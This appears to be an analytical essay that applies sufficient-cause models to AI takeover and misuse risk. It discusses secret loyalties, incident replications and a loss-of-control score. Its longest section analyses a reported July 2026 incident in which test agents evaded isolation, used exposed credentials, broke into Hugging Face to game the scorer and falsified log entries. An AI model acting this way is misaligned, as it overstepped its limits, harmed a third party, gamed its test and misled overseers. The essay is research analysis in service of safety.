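The test is stricter than a similar idea in *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), which looks for "uniform improvements", social changes that reduce the risk of takeover or misuse without increasing the other. One candidate is a rule that AI companies must check who their customers are. This may be a uniform improvement, but it doesn't act on a shared component, because it could keep a malicious customer away from a model but would do nothing about a misaligned model inside the company. Easing competition between developers is more likely to affect both risks, since haste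 can weaken safeguards against both malicious users and misaligned models. But competition is a risk factor, so easing it makes several components less likely without definitely removing any.

#### Capability and access

Hacking skill is a fairly good candidate for a shared component. A model that became much better at breaking into computers would be more useful to criminals, and if it were misaligned, it could also reach more systems by itself. In its review of earlier work, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists deception, programming and long-term planning as abilities that could help a misaligned AI evade human control. Long-term planning is less widely shared because human attackers can do their own. Expert knowledge of biology can supply the last component of a biological misuse catastrophe, but it is only one of many possible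 means to a takeover.

The pathways also need different levels of skill. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber risk partly by whether AI significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors. This depends on what those people can already do, so an AI much weaker than the best human hackers might qualify. A takeover would require enough skill to overcome the obstacles the AI faced. Suppose misuse needs a hacking score of 40 on some scale, and a takeover that depends on hacking needs 90. Keeping every model below 40 would remove the component from both pathways, but a cap between 40 and 90 would remove it only from the takeover.

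Access mostly fails the test for a shared component, even though the table marks it as required everywhere. In biological misuse, access means a person can use the model, while in a sudden takeover it means the model can reach other systems. Disconnecting a model from the internet would therefore not stop someone in the same building from asking it questions, and closing every customer's account would not affect the agents a company runs internally.

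Publishing or stealing a model's weights can contribute to both takeover and misuse, because the developer can then monitor neither attackers who use a copy nor a misaligned copy that acts by itself. Publishing the weights could also make a coup harder by ending a small group's exclusive access to the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that open models help independent researchers study safety, and they consider the overall effect uncertain.

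Gradual takeover and some coups share a component, the handover of decisions to AI. If a government kept enough experienced staff to run its essential services, it would not depend on AI systems and could take decisions back from them later. Those staff could also refuse an illegal order, which would obstruct a leader who wanted an obedient AI workforce for a coup.

#### Goals

Misaligned goals are a component only of takeover, and human intent only of misuse, so a measure against one threat can make the other more dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse of a future AI that surpasses people at virtually every kind of intellectual work would be very hard without some alignment. Their reason is that nobody can carry out a complicated plan with an AI that doesn't reliably do what they want. Better alignment might therefore remove the AI's motive for takeover while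 making it more able to help someone misuse it.

Their main example is a common form of training in which people choose between a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the chosen ones. The aim is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to attackers. Training for harmlessness is meant to offset this, but users often find ways around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. A malicious developer could also use the same methods to train a model for harmful purposes from the start.

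Autonomy can also affect the two risks in opposite directions. A less autonomous AI is less likely to seize power, but it is also less able to resist someone who tries to misuse it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this a tradeoff that depends on the circumstances, not an inescapable dilemma. For instance, an AI aligned with everyone it affects would not simply do whatever its user wanted. Partial alignment might prevent a takeover without making the AI reliable enough for large-scale misuse, or it might leave the AI able to do catastrophic harm for a user and still capable of turning against people. They examine only a few techniques and acknowledge that their conclusion is speculative.

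#### Oversight and defences

Oversight means watching the AI's users in a misuse pathway and watching the AI itself in a takeover pathway, where it may act without any user request and may try to deceive whoever is monitoring it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has separate lists for safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a misaligned model, and security controls. Safeguards against malicious users must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from misuse, while those against a misaligned model must do the same for the risk of the model circumventing human control. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, argues that this wording is too vague to mean much.

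Oversight as a whole is therefore not a shared component, because testing a model for hidden goals doesn't reveal what its users want. But some of the tools it relies on are shared. Investigating either takeover or misuse requires an accurate record of what the model did, so one fault in the activity log could let both a malicious user and a misaligned model go unnoticed.

Security around the training process is more clearly relevant to both takeover and misuse. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists misaligned AI agents as possible tamperers, because such an agent could try to pass its goals on to the model that will replace it. A rule that no person or AI can change the training data or code alone would make this harder. It would also make it harder for an executive to give a model a secret loyalty. The rule would do little against ordinary cybercrime because, according to *AI Integrity*, criminals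 are unlikely to tamper with training when ransomware and theft pay better.

Secure software is the best example of a shared defence outside the AI developer. Fixing a flaw in a power company's network stops both human attackers and AI systems from exploiting it. Public health measures would help against biological misuse, but they would help against a takeover only if it involved a biological weapon, as in a fictional scenario that Chin analyses.

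Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that society's institutions matter more for misuse than for a sudden takeover, because they assume that society can't restrain a sufficiently powerful AI once it has been released. Their argument depends mostly on this assumption. A less powerful AI might still have to get past banks, police and electricity companies, so strong institutions would help prevent both misuse and sudden takeover. They do think institutions are crucial when AI takes over gradually.

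### How component size affects sharing

Whether two pathways share a component also depends on how finely one divides it. Let M be a misaligned motive, I human intent, and Q a software flaw that either a misaligned AI or a human attacker could exploit. Leaving out the other slices,

Harm = MQ + IQ = (M + I)Q.

Fixing the flaw blocks both pies. Removing M + I requires both aligning the AI and stopping the human attackers, because M + I is an OR gate that either motive alone can satisfy. This remains true even if we call M + I "harmful aims" and describe it as a component of both pies.

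The same thing happens with protections:

| Size | Component | Where it is required |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Some important protection fails | All five pathways |
| Medium | A widely used program has a serious flaw | Attacks, takeovers or coups that rely on that flaw |
| Small | One company is still using the flawed version | An attack on that company through the flaw |

If components are defined very broadly, takeover and misuse share all of them, but no single repair removes a component. This is why "weak safeguards" can appear in all four of Sienicki and Sienicki's functions even though oversight and defences each help in only some columns of the pathway table. Very narrow components are hardly ever shared. A list of every company with the flaw might have thousands of entries, and it would hide the fact that one update could protect them all.

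The most useful component is the largest one that a single change can remove, and its size depends on who makes the change. A program's maker can fix a flaw for every customer, while a hospital that uses the program can only update its own computers. The maker and the hospital could therefore correctly divide the same pathways into different components.

### Mixed pathways

Some disasters would involve both misuse and an AI with harmful goals of its own. Suppose an extremist builds and releases an AI whose goal is to rule humanity. This is misuse, because a person deliberately causes the harm. Whether it is also an AI takeover depends on whose intentions count, because the builder wanted the AI to gain power but almost nobody else did.

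A minimal sufficient cause contains only the components needed to produce the outcome. Once the AI is running with a harmful goal, it would do the same harm whether its builder intended that goal or it arose by accident, so the builder's intent doesn't belong in the same sufficient cause as the AI's motive. The intent belongs one step earlier, as one way of supplying that motive. Arresting the builder could therefore prevent the disaster only before the AI is released.

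*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay about AI systems that hide their goals, classifies those goals by origin and content. A goal may be intentional or accidental, and it may be loyalty to a particular person or organisation, or something else. The essay considers tampering by ideological extremists unlikely, because few people both hold an extreme ideology and have the means to tamper with an AI's training. Self-interested insiders are much more common, so anyone who does tamper is more likely to plant a loyalty than an ideology.

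*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty more narrowly. Someone must have intentionally made the model advance the interests of a specific actor, called the "principal", without disclosing this to the people who use or check the model. The model may act on the loyalty only after a particular signal, or it may constantly look for chances to help the principal. It may take one fixed action or use its own judgement.

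The research agenda describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained open models to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors with a realistic level of access who could only observe the models' behaviour failed to tell them from ordinary models. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. These loyalties were narrow, and it is still unknown whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself how best to serve its principal.

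A secretly loyal AI is aligned with its principal and misaligned with everyone else, so its maker has to solve much of the alignment problem. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explicitly includes the condition that the principal must be able to train the AI to be loyal. If alignment turns out to be very hard, the attempt may fail and leave the AI with some other hidden goal. The difficulty of alignment would then remove a component of the coup and supply a component of a takeover. According to the essay on hidden motives, this may not deter everyone, since some people might accept a 90 percent risk of AI takeover for a 10 percent chance of commanding a superintelligence.

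Some defences against secret loyalties work only because somebody planted the loyalty. Developers can restrict who can change the training process, and tampering may leave traces in data or logs. The threat of punishment may deter people from trying. Auditors can also focus on a fairly short list of likely principals, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* counts as an advantage over accidental misalignment. If the AI helps only after recognising its principal, an auditor might be able to pose as that person.

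Most of these measures would not help against a goal that emerged by accident, because there would be no culprit to deter and possibly no principal to look for. Controls on the training process would still help if a misaligned model tried to tamper with its successor, because they guard against a goal being inserted, and it makes little difference whether a person or an AI inserts it.

A model can also develop a loyalty without anyone planning it. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended. If a much more capable model developed a strong loyalty to the head of its company, that person could report it and have it removed, or could decide to use it. If they used it, the sufficient cause would include a loyalty that arose by accident in training and human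 intent that came later.

Finally, a coup could turn into a takeover. Forethought considers a group that seizes power with AI that is only pretending to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. By then the group would probably have replaced many of the soldiers and officials who could have resisted, leaving few people to help it regain control.

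## How can one test whether a component belongs in the set?

Rothman's definition of a component describes an experiment in which researchers remove one condition, keep everything else the same, and see whether the harm stops. A second experiment varies two conditions together to find out whether some of the harm requires both. Researchers can't run either experiment on a real catastrophe, but AI agents have caused many smaller disasters that they can recreate and rerun.

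### Taking one component away

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. But the agent might instead have been careless, misunderstood its task or had too much authority, and each of these causes would need a different fix.

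Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, treat an incident report as a causal claim and test it. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds the incident offline alongside a matched control that lacks only the blamed cause (the "hazard"). In the Replit example, a user reports a broken search function while code changes are banned. The program's automated tests recreate a table in the live site's database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

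For a given model, the effect of hazard H on harm h is

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)].

Here ¬H means that the hazard is absent, and "do" means that the experimenter sets whether it is present, instead of observing where it occurs. In the Replit example, τ is about 0.5. Comparing real companies with and without shared databases might give a different value, because companies with shared databases may also be careless in other ways.

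The comparison is only as good as the rebuilt incident, so Wang and colleagues set five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | In the Replit example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some behaviour causes the harm when the hazard is present | Running the tests wipes the live records |
| Harm needs the hazard | No behaviour causes the harm in the control | Even a reckless agent leaves the live records intact |
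| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Only the database that the tests use changes |
| Natural path | Ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard | Programmers run tests to check a repair |
| Fidelity to the report | Each element comes from the report or its main sources, with neutral defaults for gaps | The builders add no rule, pressure or hint |

If the hazard is reachable, is needed for the harm and is the only difference, the gap between the two harm rates is an unbiased estimate of τ for the rebuilt incident. Whether the estimate also applies to the original incident depends on the natural path and on how closely the rebuilt incident matches the report.

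ROGUE-AI used 253 reports to build 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of incident sessions and in at most 1 percent of control sessions.

The rate in the controls is low partly because Wang and colleagues require that no behaviour can cause the harm once the hazard is gone, which makes the hazard a necessary cause within each replication. A real company could also lose its data through a broken disk or a mistyped command, but the control leaves out those other sufficient causes. The 18 to 33 percent figure is more informative because it shows how often an agent doing ordinary work supplies the other components of the sufficient cause.

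To look for those other components, Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, cut each at its first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times with one thing changed. They counted the change as removing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. At least one change met this test in 118 sessions. In 62 of those, two or more changes each met it separately, as one would expect if the harm required several components together. The most common causes were that the task asked for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent never saw the hazard (53). In another 42 sessions, the agent went ahead even when a warning appeared just before the step, and no change halved the harm.

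Differences between the five models explained only 2 percent of the variation in harm rates, while differences between replications explained 75 percent. But the five models were similar, so comparing them can't reveal much about how the choice of model affects harm. Older or weaker models did repeat the harm in 23 of the 51 replications where the five had caused none. After further revisions, at least one model caused the harm at least once in 89 percent of replications.

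Of the 72 incidents that did harm outside a test or demonstration, 62 had no attacker. The harm was usually caused either by an action on the wrong target or by authority that nobody had limited. Most of these incidents therefore needed neither the human intent in the misuse pies nor the power-seeking motive in the sudden-takeover pie.

A successful replication shows that the blamed cause can produce the harm, but not that it did so in the original incident. Incident reports seldom name the model or include the conversation before the mistake. When Wang and colleagues ran the Replit replication in two commercial coding products, both asked for permission, and no records were lost in six sessions. They also had a different AI model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The two versions agreed about whether the hazard caused harm for only six of the 11 incidents.

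### When removing one thing changes nothing

A removal test can miss a real component if another pie is complete without it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, give an example from a simulated car crash. In a scene with many obstacles, numbers 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone changes nothing, because the other set is still there. Removing 1 and 3 together prevents the crash. Writing each obstacle as o with its number,

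Crash = o₃o₅o₆ + o₁o₅o₆ = (o₁ + o₃)o₅o₆.

If these are the only two sets, removing obstacle 5 would also work, as would removing 6, which is the one the car hits.

Yaacov and colleagues call obstacles 1 and 3 a "necessary explanation", but neither is a necessary cause in the epidemiological sense, since each is missing from one of the sufficient causes. Together they form what NASA calls a minimal prevention set, which is what an engineer needs to prevent the failure. Reproducing the failure requires a sufficient set instead.

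Searching for these sets by brute force quickly becomes impractical. With 19 obstacles there are 524,288 possible combinations. The method published by Yaacov and colleagues in October 2026 finds a prevention set in four steps:

1. Try 50 random changes to the obstacles and note which ones prevent the crash.
2. Score each obstacle as 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest successful group that includes it.
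3. Remove obstacles in order of their scores until the crash no longer happens.
4. Put back any that did not need to go.

In every setting tested, this took fewer simulations than checking all the small groups first. On one track with 15 obstacles it took 161 instead of 442, and on the hardest track, with 19, it took 2,305 instead of 3,169.

The same search could in principle find the components of an AI incident, but it needs a list of candidates, a way to remove each one separately, and a simulator that reproduces the failure. In the driving scenes, the obstacles are the candidates. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI takeover, and the search cannot find a component that isn't on the list.

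### Varying two components together

Rothman and Greenland illustrate joint causes with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years (one person followed for one year is one person-year).

| | Does not drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

Suppose the differences are entirely causal. If the people who both smoke and drink had not smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75 percent of their cases. If they had not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 67 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some cases need both causes and so count towards both shares.

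A simple condition gives a minimum for the number of such cases. Let p₁₁ be the risk with both factors, p₁₀ the risk with only the first and p₀₁ the risk with only the second. Vanderweele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, derived a condition that guarantees that some cases come from a pie containing both:

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ > 0.

A share p₁₁ of the population would fall ill if they both smoked and drank. Some of them, at most a share p₁₀ of the population, would also fall ill from smoking without drinking, and some, at most p₀₁, from drinking without smoking. Anyone left over would fall ill from both together but from neither alone, so one of their pies must contain both. In the table, 12 − 4 − 3 = 5, so at least 5 of the 12 cases need smoking and drinking together.

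The test assumes that the groups are otherwise comparable, or that researchers have adjusted for the differences. If people who smoked and drank worked with dangerous chemicals more often, the chemicals could explain some of the 12 cases. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) describes a less demanding test for factors that never protect anyone. Under that assumption, the 1 case that occurs without either factor is included in both the 4 and the 3, so subtracting both numbers removes it twice. Adding it back gives 12 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 6. The assumption seems reasonable for smoking and cancer, but data alone can't confirm it.

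Passing the test shows that some cases need both factors. It doesn't show that all cases do, or that the factors interact physically in the body, and failing it is inconclusive. Different sets of pies can often produce the same outcomes, which makes it hard to draw pies from data. The test avoids this problem because VanderWeele and Richardson's *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* defines joint action to mean that every set that could produce the outcomes includes a pie containing both factors.

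Someone who looks only for departures from multiplication may miss joint action. In the cancer table, smoking multiplies the rate by 4, drinking multiplies it by 3, and the two together multiply it by 12, exactly as multiplication predicts. Yet at least 5 of the 12 cases need both. For real data on lung cancer, VanderWeele and Knol give risks of 0.11 percent with neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95 percent with smoking, 0.67 percent with asbestos and 4.5 percent with both. The combined effect is smaller than multiplication predicts, but the combined risk exceeds the sum of the two separate risks by 2.88 percentage points, so the data easily pass the test for joint action.

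Experiments by Wang and colleagues allow a rough version of this test for an AI agent. The researchers reran the replications that each model had failed most often, keeping the hazard but removing any pressure from the task. GPT-5.6-sol then caused harm in 16 percent of sessions, compared with at least 85 percent with the pressure. In the controls, which had the pressure but no hazard, models caused harm at most about 1 percent of the time. The harm therefore depended on both the hazard and the pressure in roughly two-thirds of the sessions that had both (85 − 16 − 1 = 68). This estimate is approximate because the control figure covers all the replications, while the other two cover only those that the model often failed.

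The calculation also assumes that each session has a fixed outcome under each combination, but the same agent may wipe a database on one run and leave it intact on the next. *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) studies sufficient causes for outcomes that vary by chance.

Vanderweele and Robins also give conditions for three factors. By the same reasoning as before, some harm must need all three if

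p₁₁₁ − p₁₁₀ − p₁₀₁ − p₀₁₁ > 0,

where each subtracted term is the risk with one factor missing. This is the kind of evidence needed to show that a takeover requires, say, skills, a motive and failed oversight together.

### Must motive, capability and evasion coincide?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, propose a score with three such factors. They are misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E), much like METR's motive, means and opportunity. Huang and colleagues measured them in 13 leading models with 29 tasks. Each factor gets an average score between 0 and 1, and the overall loss-of-control score is

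LoC = M × C × E.

Huang and colleagues multiply the three factors because they think loss of control requires all of them. Sienicki and Sienicki objected to multiplying factors in this way.

They then tested the models in 400 simulated cases, with 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Across individual pairs of model and scenario, it was 0.57. Because 13 models is a small sample, the 95 percent interval for the first correlation is wide, at roughly 0.54 to 0.95 when calculated with a standard method.

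The score therefore seems useful for predicting which models will fail these tests. There is also some evidence that capability alone does not explain the failures, since GPT-5.2 failed less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro. The correlations don't show whether all three factors are necessary.

One difficulty is that Huang and colleagues count a case as a failure only if the model both carries out the harmful aim and escapes the monitor, which makes some capability and some evasion necessary by definition. They also built every scenario by combining one aspect of each factor, so no scenario was designed to test whether harm could happen with only two factors.

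The definition of failure does not include motive, but the scenarios often give the model one. In one published example, the model is instructed to keep a forbidden copy of a dangerous file, so it could fail by obeying, without any misaligned motive of its own.

Another difficulty is that Huang and colleagues report no comparison with an additive score, such as the average of M, C and E. The two kinds of score often rank models in the same order. Suppose one model scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.35 on the three factors, and another scores 0.45, 0.7 and 0.55. The products are about 0.06 and 0.17, and the averages are about 0.42 and 0.57, so the second model looks riskier either way. The results differ sharply for a model that scores 0, 0.9 and 0.9, which has a product of 0 but an average of 0.6. None of the 13 models in the sample scored zero on any factor, since their overall scores ranged from 0.06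 to 0.17.

Huang and colleagues came closest to a joint test when they tried to make one model, Qwen3.5-27B, safer. They trained it against its worst misaligned motives, and they told the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was best at. The failure rates were:

| | Standard monitor | Monitor told what to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32% | 30% |
| Model trained against its worst motives | 25% | 22% |

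Each measure helped, which is some evidence that both motive and evasion contribute. But the figures do not pass the test for joint action. The stricter version gives 32 − 30 − 25 = −23, and the less demanding one gives 32 − 30 − 25 + 22 = −1. Failing the test isn't evidence against joint action, because factors can act jointly without passing it, and because each measure only weakened a factor rather than removing it.

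A better experiment would compare the case in which all three factors are present with three cases, each missing a different factor. It would also have to count the damage itself, because under the present definition of failure, a perfect monitor reduces failures to zero even if the model has already done the damage. If the monitor could also step in to prevent damage, this count would show whether evasion matters to the harm. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that how the three factors interact remains an open question.

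### From small harms to catastrophes

A small incident can provide evidence about a catastrophe if both depend on the same component. Suppose an agent could begin a takeover by using passwords left within its reach. If removing the passwords stops a small theft, it should also stop a takeover that depends on the same theft, but not one that begins in some other way.

One incident can also disprove a claim that a component is necessary. A single case of an agent destroying data without an attacker shows that such losses don't require one. Proving that a component is necessary is much harder, because even if a thousand incidents all involved it, there could still be a sufficient cause that doesn't include it.

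Some components are easier to test on a small scale than others. The biology trials with volunteers tested help from AI directly, and a developer can test a monitor by switching it off in a simulation. Defences outside the developer are harder to test. The replications by Wang and colleagues ran offline on invented data, so they contained no police, banks or governments that might have stopped something larger. Even for the break-in at Hugging Face, the researchers could rebuild only the agents' first step towards coordinating, not their escape from the test environment. A session that typically lasts 3 to 12 turns also cannot reproduce the gradual loss of skills that makes an institution dependent on AI.

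Detecting rare failures takes many runs. If a model causes no harm in 15 sessions, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20 percent, and after 30 clean sessions it could be about 11 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean sessions. Short simulations may be cheap enough for this, since rerunning the replications for a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. But if the simulation is unrealistic, even 30,000 runs may not show how often the model would cause harm in real use.

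A misaligned motive may be the hardest component to test, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Huang and colleagues found that models were already good at recognising monitoring and other features of their situation, with an average score of 0.71 out of 1, but were much less inclined to sabotage the monitoring. Test recognition matters less for accidents like the Replit deletion, where the agent usually doesn't notice the danger. But a model waiting for a real opportunity could behave well both with and without the hazard. The measured effect, τ, would then be zero even though the model would exploit the hazard later.

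## Which causes combined in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents launching an attack without authorisation. Two detailed reports followed, so this is a rare chance to draw a pie for a serious AI incident.

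### What happened

OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both took ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of hidden data, the "flag", as proof.

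Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no internet access. But they all fetched software from the same internal service, and some began using it to leave messages for one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the internal model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

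The agents first got data out of a Hugging Face server early on July 11. Early on July 12, a large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. By that day, the agents had run code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI first found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

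Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. At first the agents had seemed to be after the answers to the test, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. But within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

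OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. Both accounts are partly true. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 were also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts.

### Taking the slices out

The pie has five named slices.

| Slice | What filled it | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
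| C (capability) | A very persistent internal model, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller part | No attack, or a later one |
| M (motive) | Passing the test, often on an impossible task | No attack at that time |
| T (test conditions) | OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off | A much smaller attack, or none |
| O (oversight fails) | Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning on these runs | No attack, if staff had acted on the alert |
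| D (defences fail) | A flawed shared service and exposed credentials | A delay after one repair; no attack with full isolation |

With a slice for unknown conditions,

Break-in = CMTODU₈.

A change that only delays the attack still removes a component in Rothman and Greenland's sense, although it may be little use as prevention.

Removing GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have changed nothing, because the internal model was behind the main steps and Sol's agents mostly reused what others had found. Removing the internal model would have mattered far more, although Sol might have managed a similar attack later. Neither investigation reports a run with Sol alone. The capability also depended on the number of agents. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Some of the capability was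 months old. Agents had been leaving each other messages on the shared service since May, and OpenAI trained the internal model during that period, so the idea of doing this probably came to it more readily in July.

The motive depended heavily on impossible tasks, which nobody had included on purpose. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as any other. Dropping those tasks would have removed most of the pressure to cheat. Telling the agents that the scorer looked only at the flag might have had the same effect, since many of them could then have cheated quietly and passed. But neither change would have made the agents less willing to cheat. During training, agents had begun similar searches when a file was missing or a tool didn't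 work, so another obstacle could have led them to search again later.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not investigate this. Turning the filters on would also have defeated the purpose of the test. OpenAI could more practically have used the instructions and surrounding software that it gives its commercial models. In preliminary experiments after the incident, this cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of up to 100 or more. If the number of agents that joined the attack had also fallen by a factor of 100, it would have been seven instead of 700. Seven might still have been enough for a break-in, since single agents made several of the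 key discoveries, but they would have had far less help. Less time to reason would also have helped, because the longer OpenAI let an agent reason, the more likely it was to join the attack.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, so its claim is weaker evidence than a test on an attack it had not seen.

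An alert also stops nothing unless someone acts on it. On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents that were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Oversight could therefore fail in two ways: nobody notices (n), or somebody notices and lets the run continue (r). In symbols,

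O = n + r.

Better monitoring removes only n. OpenAI now also expects its teams to pause a run if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a serious alert, which addresses r.

OpenAI's repair of the shared service is the closest thing to a real removal test. In early July, agents knocked out the service by overloading it. OpenAI found that they had taken control of it, and had a rebuilt version running on July 6 without the flaw they had used. About two days later, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. The repair had removed one way of completing the slice but left another. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world completely. That would have blocked this route whatever flaws the service contained. The service was also a common fault, because it let the agents talk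 to each other and gave them a way out.

The exposed credentials look easier to replace. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left in public view. Revoking them would have blocked that day's route, but other OpenAI agents had found six more in May, so revoking the 14 would most likely have only delayed the break-in.

### How good is the evidence?

Nobody has rerun the attack with one of the causes removed, so these judgements are weaker than the matched-control results for smaller incidents. Wijk and colleagues could not have done so, because OpenAI had locked the internal model away. They spent six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, and agreed not to assess the safeguards, the extent of the damage or how the behaviour arose in training. The evidence on test conditions and oversight therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which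 has an interest in showing that its new measures would have worked.

The investigators also had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, and gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says that the investigators don't believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contain entries that the attacking agents had falsified. The falsified entries that the investigators spotted were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed a more skilful forgery. They also did not carefully check the figures on the attacking agents' motives.

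Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. If different instructions and software can make such behaviour 100 times rarer, the original wording matters a lot. However, Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified weakness.

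### Which slice gets the blame?

Most commentators have focused on one or two of the causes. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that the system had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, disagreed because he thought hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Both spoke by July 22, and later evidence favours Hobbhahn. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but they rarely stopped.

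Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, gave Fortune (2026) a milder description, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This is compatible with what Wijk and colleagues found. One agent kept using stolen credentials but held back on ethical grounds from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, so an agent can know that it is trespassing without wanting to do damage.

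Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, blamed poor isolation and monitoring. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's news report *OpenAI*. The company also calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and lists impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, all of which concern the models and the test. The list omits the June 27 decision to let the run continue, although OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere that it could have responded sooner.

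Public authorities have concentrated on OpenAI's conduct. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from the company. The coalition blames missing safeguards and oversight, though the announcement wrongly describes the internal model as released. This focus makes sense because a government can hold a company responsible for its safeguards but can't prosecute a model for its motives. Criminal law is also a poor fit because, as the security expert Marcus Hutchins says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the offence is to hack a website *knowingly*, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack anyone.

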